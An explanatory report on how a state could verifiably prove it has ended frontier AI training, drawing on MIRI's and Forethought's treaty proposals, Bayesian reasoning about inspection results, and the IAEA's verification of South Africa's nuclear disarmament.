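# Proving that a state has abandoned its national frontier AI training program

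## What would a state have to prove, and who would ask for the proof?

Frontier training is the training of an artificial intelligence (AI) model with computing power near or above the largest amounts in use, or above whatever limit an agreement sets. Most of it happens in the United States and China. Several proposals for governing AI internationally would have states give up frontier training, either because one joint project would do it for everybody or because it would stop everywhere. In both cases, a state that says it has ended its own program (the closing state) has to persuade a group of other states (the coalition) that this is true. This is hard because the closing state has to show that no frontier training is happening anywhere under its control.

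No state has yet closed a frontier AI program under inspection. The evidence on AI is therefore limited to proposals and technical tests, and practical experience comes from weapons programs, especially those of South Africa, Libya and Iraq.

### What a frontier training program consists of

An AI model is physically a file of numbers, hundreds of billions or more, called the model weights. Training starts with nearly random weights. Computers run the model on a batch of data, measure how far its output is from the target, shift every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, counted in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). After training, computers run the finished model to answer requests, which is called inference, and the weights stay fixed.

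A state that gave up frontier training would normally want to keep inference, since its hospitals and offices would go on using AI. Training and inference run on the same chips in the same buildings, so a data center drawing full power doesn't by itself show which one is happening. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning, a common training method, also looks just like inference. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the weights are adjusted to favor the better ones.

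The most useful account of a program's parts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has drafted a treaty to stop the development of AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the 2026 conference version of the proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, bases its case for verification on AI chips, which are expensive and specialized. Frontier work needs thousands of them. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a standard unit of comparison, cost about $500,000 in 2025. The supply also depends on a few companies. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds.

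The chips sit in data centers, with cooling, a large power supply, and fast cables that let thousands of processors work as one machine. The rest of the program consists of the training data, the code that runs the training, the weights of finished and half-finished models, and the researchers who know how to make it work. MIRI's *New Report*, the post that announced the draft treaty, gives a rough guess that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. Chips and power lines leave invoices and show up in photographs, but weights and code fit on drives that one person can carry, and a researcher who changes jobs still remembers which methods worked.

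A national program may be run by a government laboratory or by private companies that train their models under the state's jurisdiction. Article I of the full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), covers both, because each party must prevent the forbidden development "within their borders and jurisdictions". A government could declare in good faith that frontier training has stopped and be wrong because a private company lied to it, a difficulty that a military program mostly lacks.

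### Who would ask

One answer comes from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes itself as closer to work in progress than to a finished paper. "AGI" here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than people can. The 2026 paper proposes a joint project modeled on Intelsat, the organization through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. Nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, would finance the project and agree to ban frontier training outside it. The draft treaty text sets the threshold at 10^27 FLOP (a 1 followed by 27 zeros), above which members could train only with the project's approval and under its oversight.

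Proof would be needed from states that stay out of the project. A non-member that stops frontier training would be "in good standing". Such states would share a reserved 10 percent of the project's equity, half of it split equally among countries and half by population. They could buy access to the project's models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI against their sovereignty. States not in good standing would get none of this and would lose all AI-related trade. The scheme deliberately makes the gap between the two positions very large, which also gives a state a strong reason to say that it has stopped when it has not.

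Forethought's sketch contains two different tests for good standing. In the main proposal, countries qualify if they "agree to stop". In the draft treaty text, they qualify if they have "verifiably not themselves tried" to train above the limit without permission and have not committed cyber attacks or other aggression against members. A state that has already done a large training run could pass the first test on the day it signs, but might never pass the second. The word "themselves" also leaves it unclear whether a private company's run counts against its country. Forethought offers no procedure for verifying that a country meets the second test.

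The draft is clearer about who decides. Whether a non-member is in good standing is a major decision, which requires two thirds of the votes, and votes are allocated by equity. The United States would hold 52 percent, so nobody could reach two thirds without it. The main proposal also requires the consent of two thirds of the founding members, so the closing state would have to convince the United States first and probably five other founders as well. The draft doesn't say whether a state is in good standing by default. If it isn't, a few doubtful members could block its approval indefinitely, and if it is, a few friendly members could protect it even if it cheated.

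MIRI's draft has no joint project to join. Everybody stops, and everybody asks everybody else for proof. The thresholds are the same in the 2025 text, the conference version and the later summary:

- Training above 10^24 FLOP is off limits.
- So is further training of an existing model ("post-training") above 10^23 FLOP.
- Anything above 10^22 FLOP needs approval and monitoring.

MIRI presents these numbers as best guesses that negotiators could change. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would govern by consensus and approve inspections at short notice. Both countries would also keep checking with their own intelligence services. A state that failed to convince them would lose trade, and the draft also provides for sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities concerned.

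MIRI's ban starts at a thousandth of Forethought's limit, and it would catch a lot of models that already exist. By MIRI's account, some 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a well-known Chinese model, at about 4 × 10^24. The choice of limit settles how large a thing the closing state must prove absent. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion operations a second in the number format that the draft uses for counting, and the rest is division:

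| H100 chips running together | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP (MIRI's ban) | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP (Forethought's limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 2,000 years |
| 6,000 | 2 days | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 4 months |

Real training runs get perhaps half of the rated speed, which doubles these times, but newer chips shorten them again. Even so, the coalition is looking for something on the scale of a major company's main site under Forethought's limit, and for as little as a single mid-sized building under MIRI's.

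MIRI would leave clusters of up to sixteen chips unmonitored. *An International Agreement* defends that cap by arguing that it makes an illegally large run "infeasibly slow". This seems right for training a new model at 10^24 FLOP. It is less convincing for post-training, because a state that still had an old model could secretly run sixteen chips at full speed and reach the limit of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks.

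### What "we have stopped" has to mean

The sentence "we have stopped" contains at least four separate claims:

1. The sites that the coalition knows about no longer do frontier training.
2. No hidden site does it either.
3. The program's assets (chips, weights, code, records, staff) are gone or under watch.
4. A restart would take long enough for the coalition to notice it in time.

Known and hidden sites call for different kinds of evidence. Inspectors can visit the known sites, although they still need a way to tell training from inference. Hidden sites are not on any list, so inspectors can only search where one is likely to be. If they find nothing, the coalition has to decide how strongly that suggests there is no hidden site.

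A state's assets matter even if all training has ended, because training can be resumed as easily as it was stopped, with a command at a keyboard. The weights of existing models are a particular worry, since whoever holds them can skip most of the work. MIRI's lower limit for post-training fits this concern. The draft counts any further training of a model from before the agreement as post-training, and so allows it only a tenth of the computing that a new model may use. Forethought's test of good standing has no similar provision. The test covers whether a state has tried to train above the limit and whether it has attacked members, but not what the state still owns, so a peaceful state could pass while keeping a warehouse full of idle chips and the weights of its best models.

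The claim about restarting is a forecast, and it bears most directly on the coalition's safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. With rivals that close, a program that could resume within a week has not meaningfully closed, even if its owner is honest today. The danger is much smaller if the state would need two years to buy chips and rehire staff, with inspectors in the country, even if it is lying about its intentions. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice, and during that year the other parties may act to make sure it does not keep the capacity to build what the treaty forbids.

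The claims also support one another. A chip that inspectors saw shredded cannot be running in a hidden site. But if a few thousand chips are unaccounted for, the claim that there are no hidden sites is weaker, even if inspectors find no violations in any known building.

### Correctness and completeness

The process would start with a declaration, the closing state's formal account of its sites, chips, models, staff and past work. Nuclear inspectors check such a document for correctness, meaning that what it lists is true, and completeness, meaning that it leaves nothing out.

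Suppose a state declares four data centers that hold 50,000 chips in total and says they are now used only for inference. Inspectors visit all four, count 50,000 chips, and find no training. If the state has another 6,000 chips in a fifth building that it did not mention, its declaration is correct but incomplete. Inspectors could count chips in the four declared buildings for years without learning of the fifth, but they might discover it from invoices for 56,000 chips.

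Whether the omission matters depends on the limit the agreement sets. If the 6,000 chips are H100s, the fifth building could finish a training run at MIRI's limit over a weekend, but would need at least five years to finish one at Forethought's limit.

A state can cooperate fully at every site it has declared without settling the main question, which is whether it has other sites. Access to the declared sites helps show that the declaration is correct, but showing that it is complete requires outside evidence, such as sales records, power consumption, satellite pictures, intelligence reports and people who talk. This is uncomfortable for an honest state, which has no undeclared site to show and can only help others look for one.

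### Where things stand in December 2026

No known agreement in force obliges any state to stop frontier training. A state that stopped tomorrow would have no international body to send its declaration to and no agreed limit to measure itself against. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist.

The document most easily mistaken for such an agreement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check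 that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the other three layers.

The accord assumes that training will continue. None of its reported terms stops or limits a training run or requires a count of chips. Companies signed for the industry side, no foreign government is a party, and the text creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. On the same day, Trump repeated his support for building data centers quickly (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

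Under the accord, the companies have since agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish. Auditors with access to frontier developers could one day be useful to a verification scheme, but their current task is to judge whether a company's controls work, which has little to do with whether a country has an undeclared program.

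The United States and China have even less to build on. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, but Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported no major breakthroughs from the meeting. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own. Neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and inspectors under MIRI's draft would have to count chips first.

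## How can finding nothing count as evidence?

If a hidden training site would make inspectors more likely to find something suspicious, then finding nothing is evidence that there is no such site. The common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is therefore false if taken literally. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, gives a short proof. The suspicion before a search is a weighted average of the suspicion after a find and the suspicion after no find, so if a find would raise suspicion, finding nothing must lower it.

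The saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" survives because finding nothing is often evidence too weak to matter. Geologists were already quoting it in the 1890s, but Dugald Bell, whom a colleague credited with the phrase, ignored it when he had good reason to. He argued in 1897 that the sea had not covered the land in the Ice Age, because it would have left traces all over the country and geologists had found very few. Bell had what the philosopher Sanford Goldberg calls "epistemic coverage". *The epistemology of absence based inference* explains that, roughly, silence from a source is good evidence if the source would usually have supplied the news had there been any. A coalition that only reads a state's press releases has no such coverage of the state closing its program, but it would have some if it had satellites over every industrial district.

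### The formula

Three numbers determine how far a clean inspection should move a member of the coalition. The first is *p*, the member's suspicion beforehand that a program is still running. The second is the miss rate, *m*, the chance that inspectors find nothing although it is. The third, *c*, is the chance that an honest state passes cleanly, without any anomaly. Then:

**chance that a program still runs after a clean inspection = pm / (pm + (1 − p)c)**

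This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence. For example, 100 closing states might look alike while 30 of them still run a program. With a miss rate of 0.2, inspectors miss 6 of those 30. If honest states always pass (c = 1), the other 70 also get a clean result. That makes 76 clean results, 6 of them false, so a clean result lowers the probability that a state still runs a program from 30 percent to about 8 percent.

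Now take a member that began at 70 percent. Of 100 such states, 70 would be cheating, and the inspection would miss 14 of them. It would also find nothing in the 30 honest states, so 14 of the 44 states with clean reports, about 32 percent, would be cheating. Both members have read the same report, accept the same miss rate and have reasoned correctly, yet one can nearly relax while the other still sees about a one-in-three chance of a secret program. The wary member would need a second, equally good and independent inspection to get down to about 9 percent, roughly where its partner stood after one.

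Much of the initial suspicion comes from a state's motive to cheat. In *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, Fetter (1996) expected the world to demand considerably more verification from countries with powerful incentives to cheat. Forethought's generous terms for states that stop would create such an incentive, so an honest state would have to overcome the extra suspicion.

Nobody can fill in these numbers precisely. For nuclear treaties, *Evaluating Arms Control Treaty Monitoring System Confidence* (Huckett, Irvahn and colleagues, 2024) presents a Bayesian framework for how much confidence inspectors can place in their counts. For a closed AI program, any miss rate is still an educated guess. The formula is useful anyway, because members who use it have to say whether they disagree about the state's motives or about the quality of the search.

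The same reasoning limits what a skeptic can conclude from a clean result. Read the Sequences discusses the example of Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, who in 1942 treated the lack of sabotage by Japanese Americans as an ominous sign. Sabotage would surely have raised Warren's suspicion, so its absence should have lowered it, if only slightly. A coalition member may believe that the closing state is very good at hiding things, and so assume a high miss rate and give a clean result little weight, but it cannot count that result as a further sign of guilt.

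### What poor records do

Honest states don't always pass. A company loses an invoice, or scraps broken chips without any paperwork, and the totals no longer match. After an anomaly, the chance that a program still runs is p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)(1 − c)). The results below keep the miss rate at 0.2 and vary only the suspicion and the records:

| Suspicion beforehand | Chance that an honest state passes | Suspicion after a clean result | Suspicion after an anomaly |
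|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.95 (good records) | 8% | 87% |
| 30% | 0.5 (poor records) | 15% | 41% |
| 70% | 0.95 (good records) | 33% | 97% |
| 70% | 0.5 (poor records) | 48% | 79% |

An anomaly is nearly conclusive evidence of a violation if the state has kept good records. When records are poor, half of all honest states would also produce an anomaly, so finding one raises the mildly suspicious member's estimate that the program is running only from 30 to 41 percent. Poor records also weaken clean results. If a state with poor records passes, the wary member still sees about an even chance that the program is running. Iraq was in this position for years because of its missing records.

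The calculation assumes that poor records make honest states fail more often but don't change the miss rate. This is reasonable if cheating states prepare their paperwork with care. If their records were just as messy by accident, the errors would expose half of the cheating states that now go undetected. The miss rate would fall to 0.1, and a clean result would be as reassuring as it was with good records. But half of all honest states would still show an anomaly that was only weak evidence of cheating.

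Inspectors can follow up an anomaly. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, identified many discrepancies in South Africa's accounts and then resolved them, according to its *Director General's Statement on the Occasion of the Presentation* by South Africa's foreign minister. Each discrepancy that inspectors trace to an innocent cause removes a false alarm and so raises *c* again. Even so, the agency reported only that it had found "no indication" of anything amiss, and its head said categorical statements in this area were impossible.

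### Catching cheats without accusing everyone

A coalition would like a low miss rate and a high pass rate for honest states, but improving one worsens the other. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, worked this out for limits on nuclear tests. A seismic instrument estimates the size of an explosion, and the inspecting side has to choose the reading above which it will accuse the other of a violation. A lower threshold catches more violations but also produces more false accusations. For AI, the equivalent might be the number of missing chips that counts as an anomaly. A threshold of ten missing chips would catch most cheats, but it would also flag most honest states with large data centers.

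False accusations also affect whether a state cheats. Weissenberger assumes that a state open to temptation ranks the outcomes in this order, from best to worst: cheating undetected, complying and having this accepted, cheating and being challenged, and complying but being challenged anyway. With illustrative scores of 10, 7, 2 and 0 and a miss rate of 0.2, cheating scores 3.6 on average. Complying scores 7 if honest states always pass, but only 3.5 if the coalition wrongly accuses half of them, which makes cheating the better choice. So the suspicion that goes into the formula partly depends on how the coalition inspects.

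In Weissenberger's analysis, the inspectors don't know whether a state will comply regardless of what they do, cheat regardless, or cheat only if it isn't deterred. If the state is likely enough to be deterrable, they should set their threshold to deter it. Otherwise, they should set it by the probabilities alone.

### Several methods, or many years

If one search misses a fifth of programs, adding more searches can catch some of the rest. Three methods that each have a miss rate of 0.2 and fail independently would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 percent. If honest states always pass, finding nothing would then lower a suspicion of 30 percent to about 0.3 percent. But if whatever makes one method miss a program makes the others miss it too, the joint miss rate is still 0.2, and the suspicion falls only to 8 percent, as it would after a single search.

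The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, illustrates this. The plane's two recorders each carried a beacon meant to send out a sound signal under water. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) put the chance that a beacon survived the crash at 0.8. They capped the chance that a ship passing close enough would hear a working beacon at 0.9, because figures from manufacturers and operators tend to be optimistic. With these figures, the ship would hear neither beacon 8 percent of the time if the beacons fail independently, and 28 percent of the time if they always fail together.

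After Air France Flight 447 crashed, ships listened for its two beacons for 31 days. They passed over the area where the wreck lay but heard nothing, apparently because both beacons had failed. In *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), A. H. Welsh points out that later searchers would not have found the plane if they had treated that area as ruled out. They found it in April 2011, after a week of searching guided by a new probability map. The map was made by applying Bayes' rule to 75,000 possible positions of the wreck, and each failed search lowered the probability of the places it had covered, but not to zero. According to *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014), the correct approach would have been to calculate the wreck's position and the state of the beacons jointly, which allows for the possibility that the beacons were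 silent as well as the possibility that they were working but nobody heard them.

A coalition can allow for broken methods in the same way. Suppose that a search misses only 5 percent of programs when it works, but that there is a 20 percent chance that it doesn't work against this state, perhaps because the state has learned what the analysts look for. The overall miss rate is then 24 percent. Repeating the search ten times lowers that to 20 percent, and further repeats don't help. Stone and colleagues assumed a 70 percent chance that the first six days of the search by air and ship had been ineffective for reasons they didn't know.

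For the same reason, years of clean inspections can be weaker evidence than they seem. Fetter observes that a decade without signs of cheating may greatly increase confidence even though the cumulative chance of detection hardly rises, since a dozen hidden bombs need not emit any signal inspectors could detect. The same is true of model weights on a drive in a safe. A secret training site, however, draws power and employs people every month, so years of finding nothing are better evidence against a running program than against stored weights.

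*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers of checks for large-scale AI. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If the layers were fully independent and each missed half of all violations, all six together would miss less than 2 percent.

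That looks optimistic for the three layers that rely on people. Whistleblowing and interviews both need somebody who knows about the program to reveal it. A small, loyal staff could defeat both, and a foreign intelligence service would find it hard to recruit from. Many of the technical devices have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Each extra layer also gives an honest state another chance to fail. If it has a 95 percent chance of passing each of six independent checks, it will pass all six only about 74 percent of the time.

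### A search for what?

Nobody can calculate a miss rate without first specifying what the inspectors are looking for. Fetter describes the goal of the IAEA's nuclear inspectors as a 90 percent chance of detecting the diversion of a "significant quantity", which means 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. The deadline for detection is one month for material that is nearly ready for a weapon. The National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) instead estimates the largest undeclared stockpile or production activity that might go undetected.

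For AI, how much finding nothing proves depends heavily on the size of the computing cluster being sought. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips, and might fail below that. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 were developed with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

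How much a clean search proves therefore depends on the limit in the agreement. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s, a tenth of the size that satellites reliably find, would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days at the chips' rated speed, and Forethought's limit of 10^27 in about 32 years. A clean satellite survey is strong evidence that nobody is breaking Forethought's limit, but much weaker evidence that nobody is breaking MIRI's. The six layers of Baker and colleagues have a similar restriction, since they are meant for thousands of chips running for several months, which is far more computing than MIRI's limit allows.

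A member that suspects several kinds of program should estimate the probability of each separately. Suppose it gives a 15 percent chance to a large hidden site and another 15 percent to a small one. Suppose also that the search would miss 5 percent of large sites and 90 percent of small ones, and that honest states always pass. After a clean result, the chance of a large site falls below 1 percent, while the chance of a small one rises slightly, to 16 percent. The map of the Atlantic changed in the same way, as each failed search raised the probability of the places that nobody had searched well.

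A search for any forbidden AI work anywhere in a country has no miss rate, so a clean result can't be given a weight. "We will not prove the negative," Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative*. Daley wants negotiators to settle how large an undeclared training run they must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly. The formula can't be used to determine how much doubt they should then accept, which is a political question.

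### When conduct is evidence

The coalition will also watch how the closing state behaves, and the same formula applies. An act counts in a state's favor to the extent that an honest state is more likely to do it than a cheating one. Here *m* becomes the chance that a cheating state would do it, and *c* becomes the chance that an honest state would.

A speech announcing the end of training is not evidence that training has ended, because honest and cheating states would both give it. Suppose that 90 percent of honest states, but only 30 percent of cheating ones, would let inspectors go anywhere at a day's notice. If the estimated chance that a state is cheating starts at 30 percent, an offer of such access lowers it to about 13 percent, and a refusal raises it to 75 percent. Baker and colleagues mention that a coalition could presume that a state which won't cooperate is in violation, as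 happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

That presumption is risky with AI. As Daley explains, inspectors in a data center could learn how quickly a state can mobilize computing power and which sites do national security work, so an honest state may have good reasons to keep them out. If half of all honest states would refuse, a refusal raises the suspicion only to about 38 percent. Inspection methods that protect secrets would also make a refusal stronger evidence, because an honest state would have fewer reasons to refuse.

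Economists who study signaling have a similar explanation for why some expensive acts are convincing and others aren't. An employer can treat a diploma as some evidence of ability if less able people find it harder to earn. The difficulty itself doesn't matter if it would deter both groups equally. A billion-dollar museum of disarmament would show that a state has the money, but not that it has closed its program, because a state that was secretly continuing could pay for one just as readily.

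Shredding AI chips in front of inspectors is a better signal, because a state that plans to resume training loses more by it than a state that doesn't. An honest state still loses something, since it could have used the chips for inference. The signal is weaker if the state might have undeclared chips, because it could shred all the declared ones and keep training on the rest.

Fetter warns that a cheating state could also present a series of fruitless surprise inspections as proof of its innocence, complain of an unjust crusade, and even plant incriminating evidence at empty sites to draw inspectors away from the real one. An inspection at the wrong site has a miss rate close to 1, so even a long series of them should hardly change anybody's mind.

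The coalition can be so suspicious that nothing the state does would reassure it. Another essay on Read the Sequences recalls the witch trials, in which accusers took it as proof of guilt whether a woman fled or stayed, since they said the devil had held back those who stayed. Scientists guard against this by writing down their predictions before an experiment. Before the first inspection, a coalition could likewise list the findings and acts that would lower its suspicion and those that would raise it.

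## Why was South Africa believed when it said it had dismantled its bombs?

As far as anyone knows, South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then voluntarily given them up. It dismantled them in secret and called in inspectors afterwards, so the IAEA had to work out what had existed and whether all of it was gone. A coalition would face much the same problem with a state that closed its AI program before any agreement existed.

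### From the halt to the disclosure

By 1989 South Africa had six finished bombs and the uranium core for a seventh. They were gun-type weapons, the simplest design, in which a propellant charge fires one piece of highly enriched uranium (HEU) into another. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), a state body, made the HEU at Pelindaba, near Pretoria. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, built all the bombs except the first at the Circle, a site about 15 kilometers away.

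F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989. The main dates after that come from the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993):

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1989 | The government decides to stop making nuclear weapons |
| February 26, 1990 | De Klerk gives a written order to take the bombs apart, melt down the uranium and return it to the AEC |
| July 10, 1991 | South Africa joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a state without nuclear weapons |
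| September 6, 1991 | The last of the HEU arrives back at the AEC |
| September 16, 1991 | A safeguards agreement takes effect, and the IAEA may now inspect all nuclear material in the country |
| October 30, 1991 | South Africa submits its declaration of nuclear material and facilities |
| March 24, 1993 | De Klerk tells parliament that the country used to have nuclear weapons |

Safeguards began only ten days after the last uranium was returned. By then Armscor had also decontaminated the Circle and handed over its equipment for melting and casting HEU. The safeguards agreement required South Africa to declare the nuclear material it had, but not what it had previously done with it, so its declaration could be complete without mentioning the bombs. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS), an American research group, Waldo Stumpf, who ran the AEC, later explained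 that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq.

Robert Kelley, who was the American weapons engineer on the IAEA's team, reports in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (2020) that Armscor kept the bombs intact but without uranium until 1993, in case the country wanted to resume the program. If this is right, for about eighteen months South Africa had the uranium at one site and the bombs it came from at another, and the IAEA knew only about the uranium.

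### Following the uranium

Four days after the safeguards agreement took effect, the IAEA's member states asked its director general to verify that South Africa's declaration was complete. This required inspectors to work out how much highly enriched uranium the country had ever made.

Natural uranium contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, the isotope that a bomb needs. An enrichment plant can't create more of it. The plant only sorts the uranium it takes in (the feed) into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted uranium, known as tails, which still contains some uranium-235. All the uranium-235 that went in must therefore have ended up somewhere:

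**uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the tails + losses**

An inspector who knows how much uranium went into an enrichment plant, how much came out as depleted tails and how much was lost can calculate how much enriched uranium the plant produced, whatever the state has declared. A chip ledger would apply the same idea by comparing the chips a state acquired with those it can show.

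According to *Vérification du nucléaire en Afrique du Sud* (1995), an article by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, the IAEA inspectors first compared the declared stock of uranium with recorded production, imports and use, and these agreed. They then calculated the uranium-235 balance, and some uranium-235 seemed to be missing at both of the country's enrichment plants. The pilot plant had made the HEU, and a larger one made low-enriched fuel for power stations.

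The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) suggested that the tails might explain this. The AEC had measured its HEU carefully but had no formal program for measuring depleted uranium, which its managers considered nearly worthless. Cochran's *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (1994) shows how large the resulting uncertainty was. The AEC had stored the pilot plant's tails in layers in some 600 cylinders, and their uranium-235 content had varied between 0.2 and 0.6 percent over the years. The AEC put the average at 0.456 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points. Across about 370 tonnes of tails, that standard deviation amounts to 263 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 25 kilograms.

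The IAEA did not publish the size of the gap. Cochran deduced it from a public statement by the AEC that two standard deviations, or 526 kilograms, was more than five times the actual gap. That would make the gap roughly 90 to 105 kilograms. By Cochran's figures, a simple Hiroshima-type bomb needs about 55 kilograms of uranium-235, so the missing material might have been enough for nearly two bombs.

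The gap might also have been due to measurement error alone. If the errors follow a normal distribution, an honest state with tails data this poor would show a shortfall of 95 kilograms or more about 36 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent for a state that had hidden enough material for one bomb. These probabilities are so close that the gap was very weak evidence either way.

The inspectors therefore also asked whether the pilot plant could have made more HEU than South Africa had declared. The AEC gave them its operating logs, which recorded each day which parts of the plant were running, how much uranium went in, and what came out. The logs also covered shutdowns, including an interruption in production from August 1979 to July 1981. The AEC could also supply electricity data for the years since 1980. South Africa's enrichment method used a lot of power, so a secret production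 run should have shown up in the electricity data as well as in the logs. The IAEA found the records consistent with one another and with the declared production.

The plant began producing HEU in January 1978 and had made enough for the first bomb by the second half of 1979, before the electricity data start. For that period the inspectors had to rely on the other records.

Safeguards rules require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of the AEC's went back to the mid-1970s. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of recollections published by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, the inspectors call this luck. One of them recalls reconstructing 15 years of operations with hand calculators. Old records are useful only if they are genuine, and South Africa let the inspectors take samples abroad, where the FBI and agencies from other countries tested the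 age of the paper and ink and all came to the same result. The inspector who had done the calculations had never doubted the records, because he thought nobody could fake the personal quirks of the people who kept them.

Testing a log's age can't show that an entry was true when it was written. But deceiving the inspectors of 1992 would have required a clerk in 1978 to keep consistent false logs for an inspection that nobody was then planning, since South Africa was outside the NPT and had refused to let the IAEA into the plant. Old operating logs are therefore much stronger evidence than a history that a state writes after deciding to declare its program.

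By September 1993, after examining many thousands of records, the IAEA had "substantially" reduced the gap at the pilot plant. The agency judged it reasonable to conclude that the uranium-235 balance was consistent with the feed, and that the plant could not have made significantly more HEU than South Africa had declared.

### Why did the gap shrink?

Published accounts differ on how the question of the apparently missing uranium was resolved. The IAEA credited discussions with AEC officials and a closer look at the records for particular periods of operation and shutdown. Von Baeckmann and colleagues point to the records of HEU that the AEC had recovered after the plant closed. This explanation is plausible. Uranium collects in pipes and equipment, and the AEC had lacked suitable instruments to measure it there, so some of the "missing" uranium may have been stuck in the plant.

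Olli Heinonen, who later headed the IAEA's safeguards department, gives a different reason in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2014). He writes that the figures came to agree because the IAEA added in previously unreported HEU from South Africa's weapons program.

Read literally, Heinonen's account implies that the 1991 declaration was incomplete. The IAEA's account is that the declaration already included the bomb uranium, as metal whose history nobody had explained. The IAEA's account seems better supported, because its inspectors audited the transfers of HEU between the AEC and Armscor and found that everything Armscor had received was back at the AEC, under safeguards, when the agreement took effect. If so, the inspectors learned from De Klerk's disclosure where the uranium had been, but they had no additional uranium to count.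 Heinonen may have meant only that South Africa had not reported what the uranium was for.

The gap at the larger plant took longer to resolve and turned out to be a bookkeeping error. For one period, the operating logs showed far more uranium-235 going into the tails store than the accounts did. The accountants had used inaccurate standard values instead of measurements, and samples from the store confirmed that the logs were right. An inspector with access only to the accounts could have kept suspecting theft or concealment for years.

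### The report that did not mention a weapons program

In its first report on the matter, dated September 4, 1992, the IAEA said it had found "no evidence" that South Africa's list of facilities or its inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. The report did not mention a weapons program. If Kelley is right, Armscor still had the bombs in its vaults at that time.

The inspectors had come close to discovering the program. Acting on information from member states, they asked to see Vastrap, a military site in the Kalahari Desert where the Soviet Union and the United States had detected preparations for a nuclear test in 1977. They found a corrugated metal building with a concrete floor, which their hosts said the air force used for storage and as a workshop. The IAEA reported no evidence that anyone had tested nuclear explosives there. This was literally true, because South Africa had dug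 two test shafts at the site but never set off a bomb in them.

They also visited Building 5000 at Pelindaba, which the AEC described as an abandoned facility for general experiments with chain reactions. Cochran thinks the early weapons work probably took place there. According to von Baeckmann and colleagues, officials readily opened such places to the inspectors but claimed not to know exactly what had gone on there.

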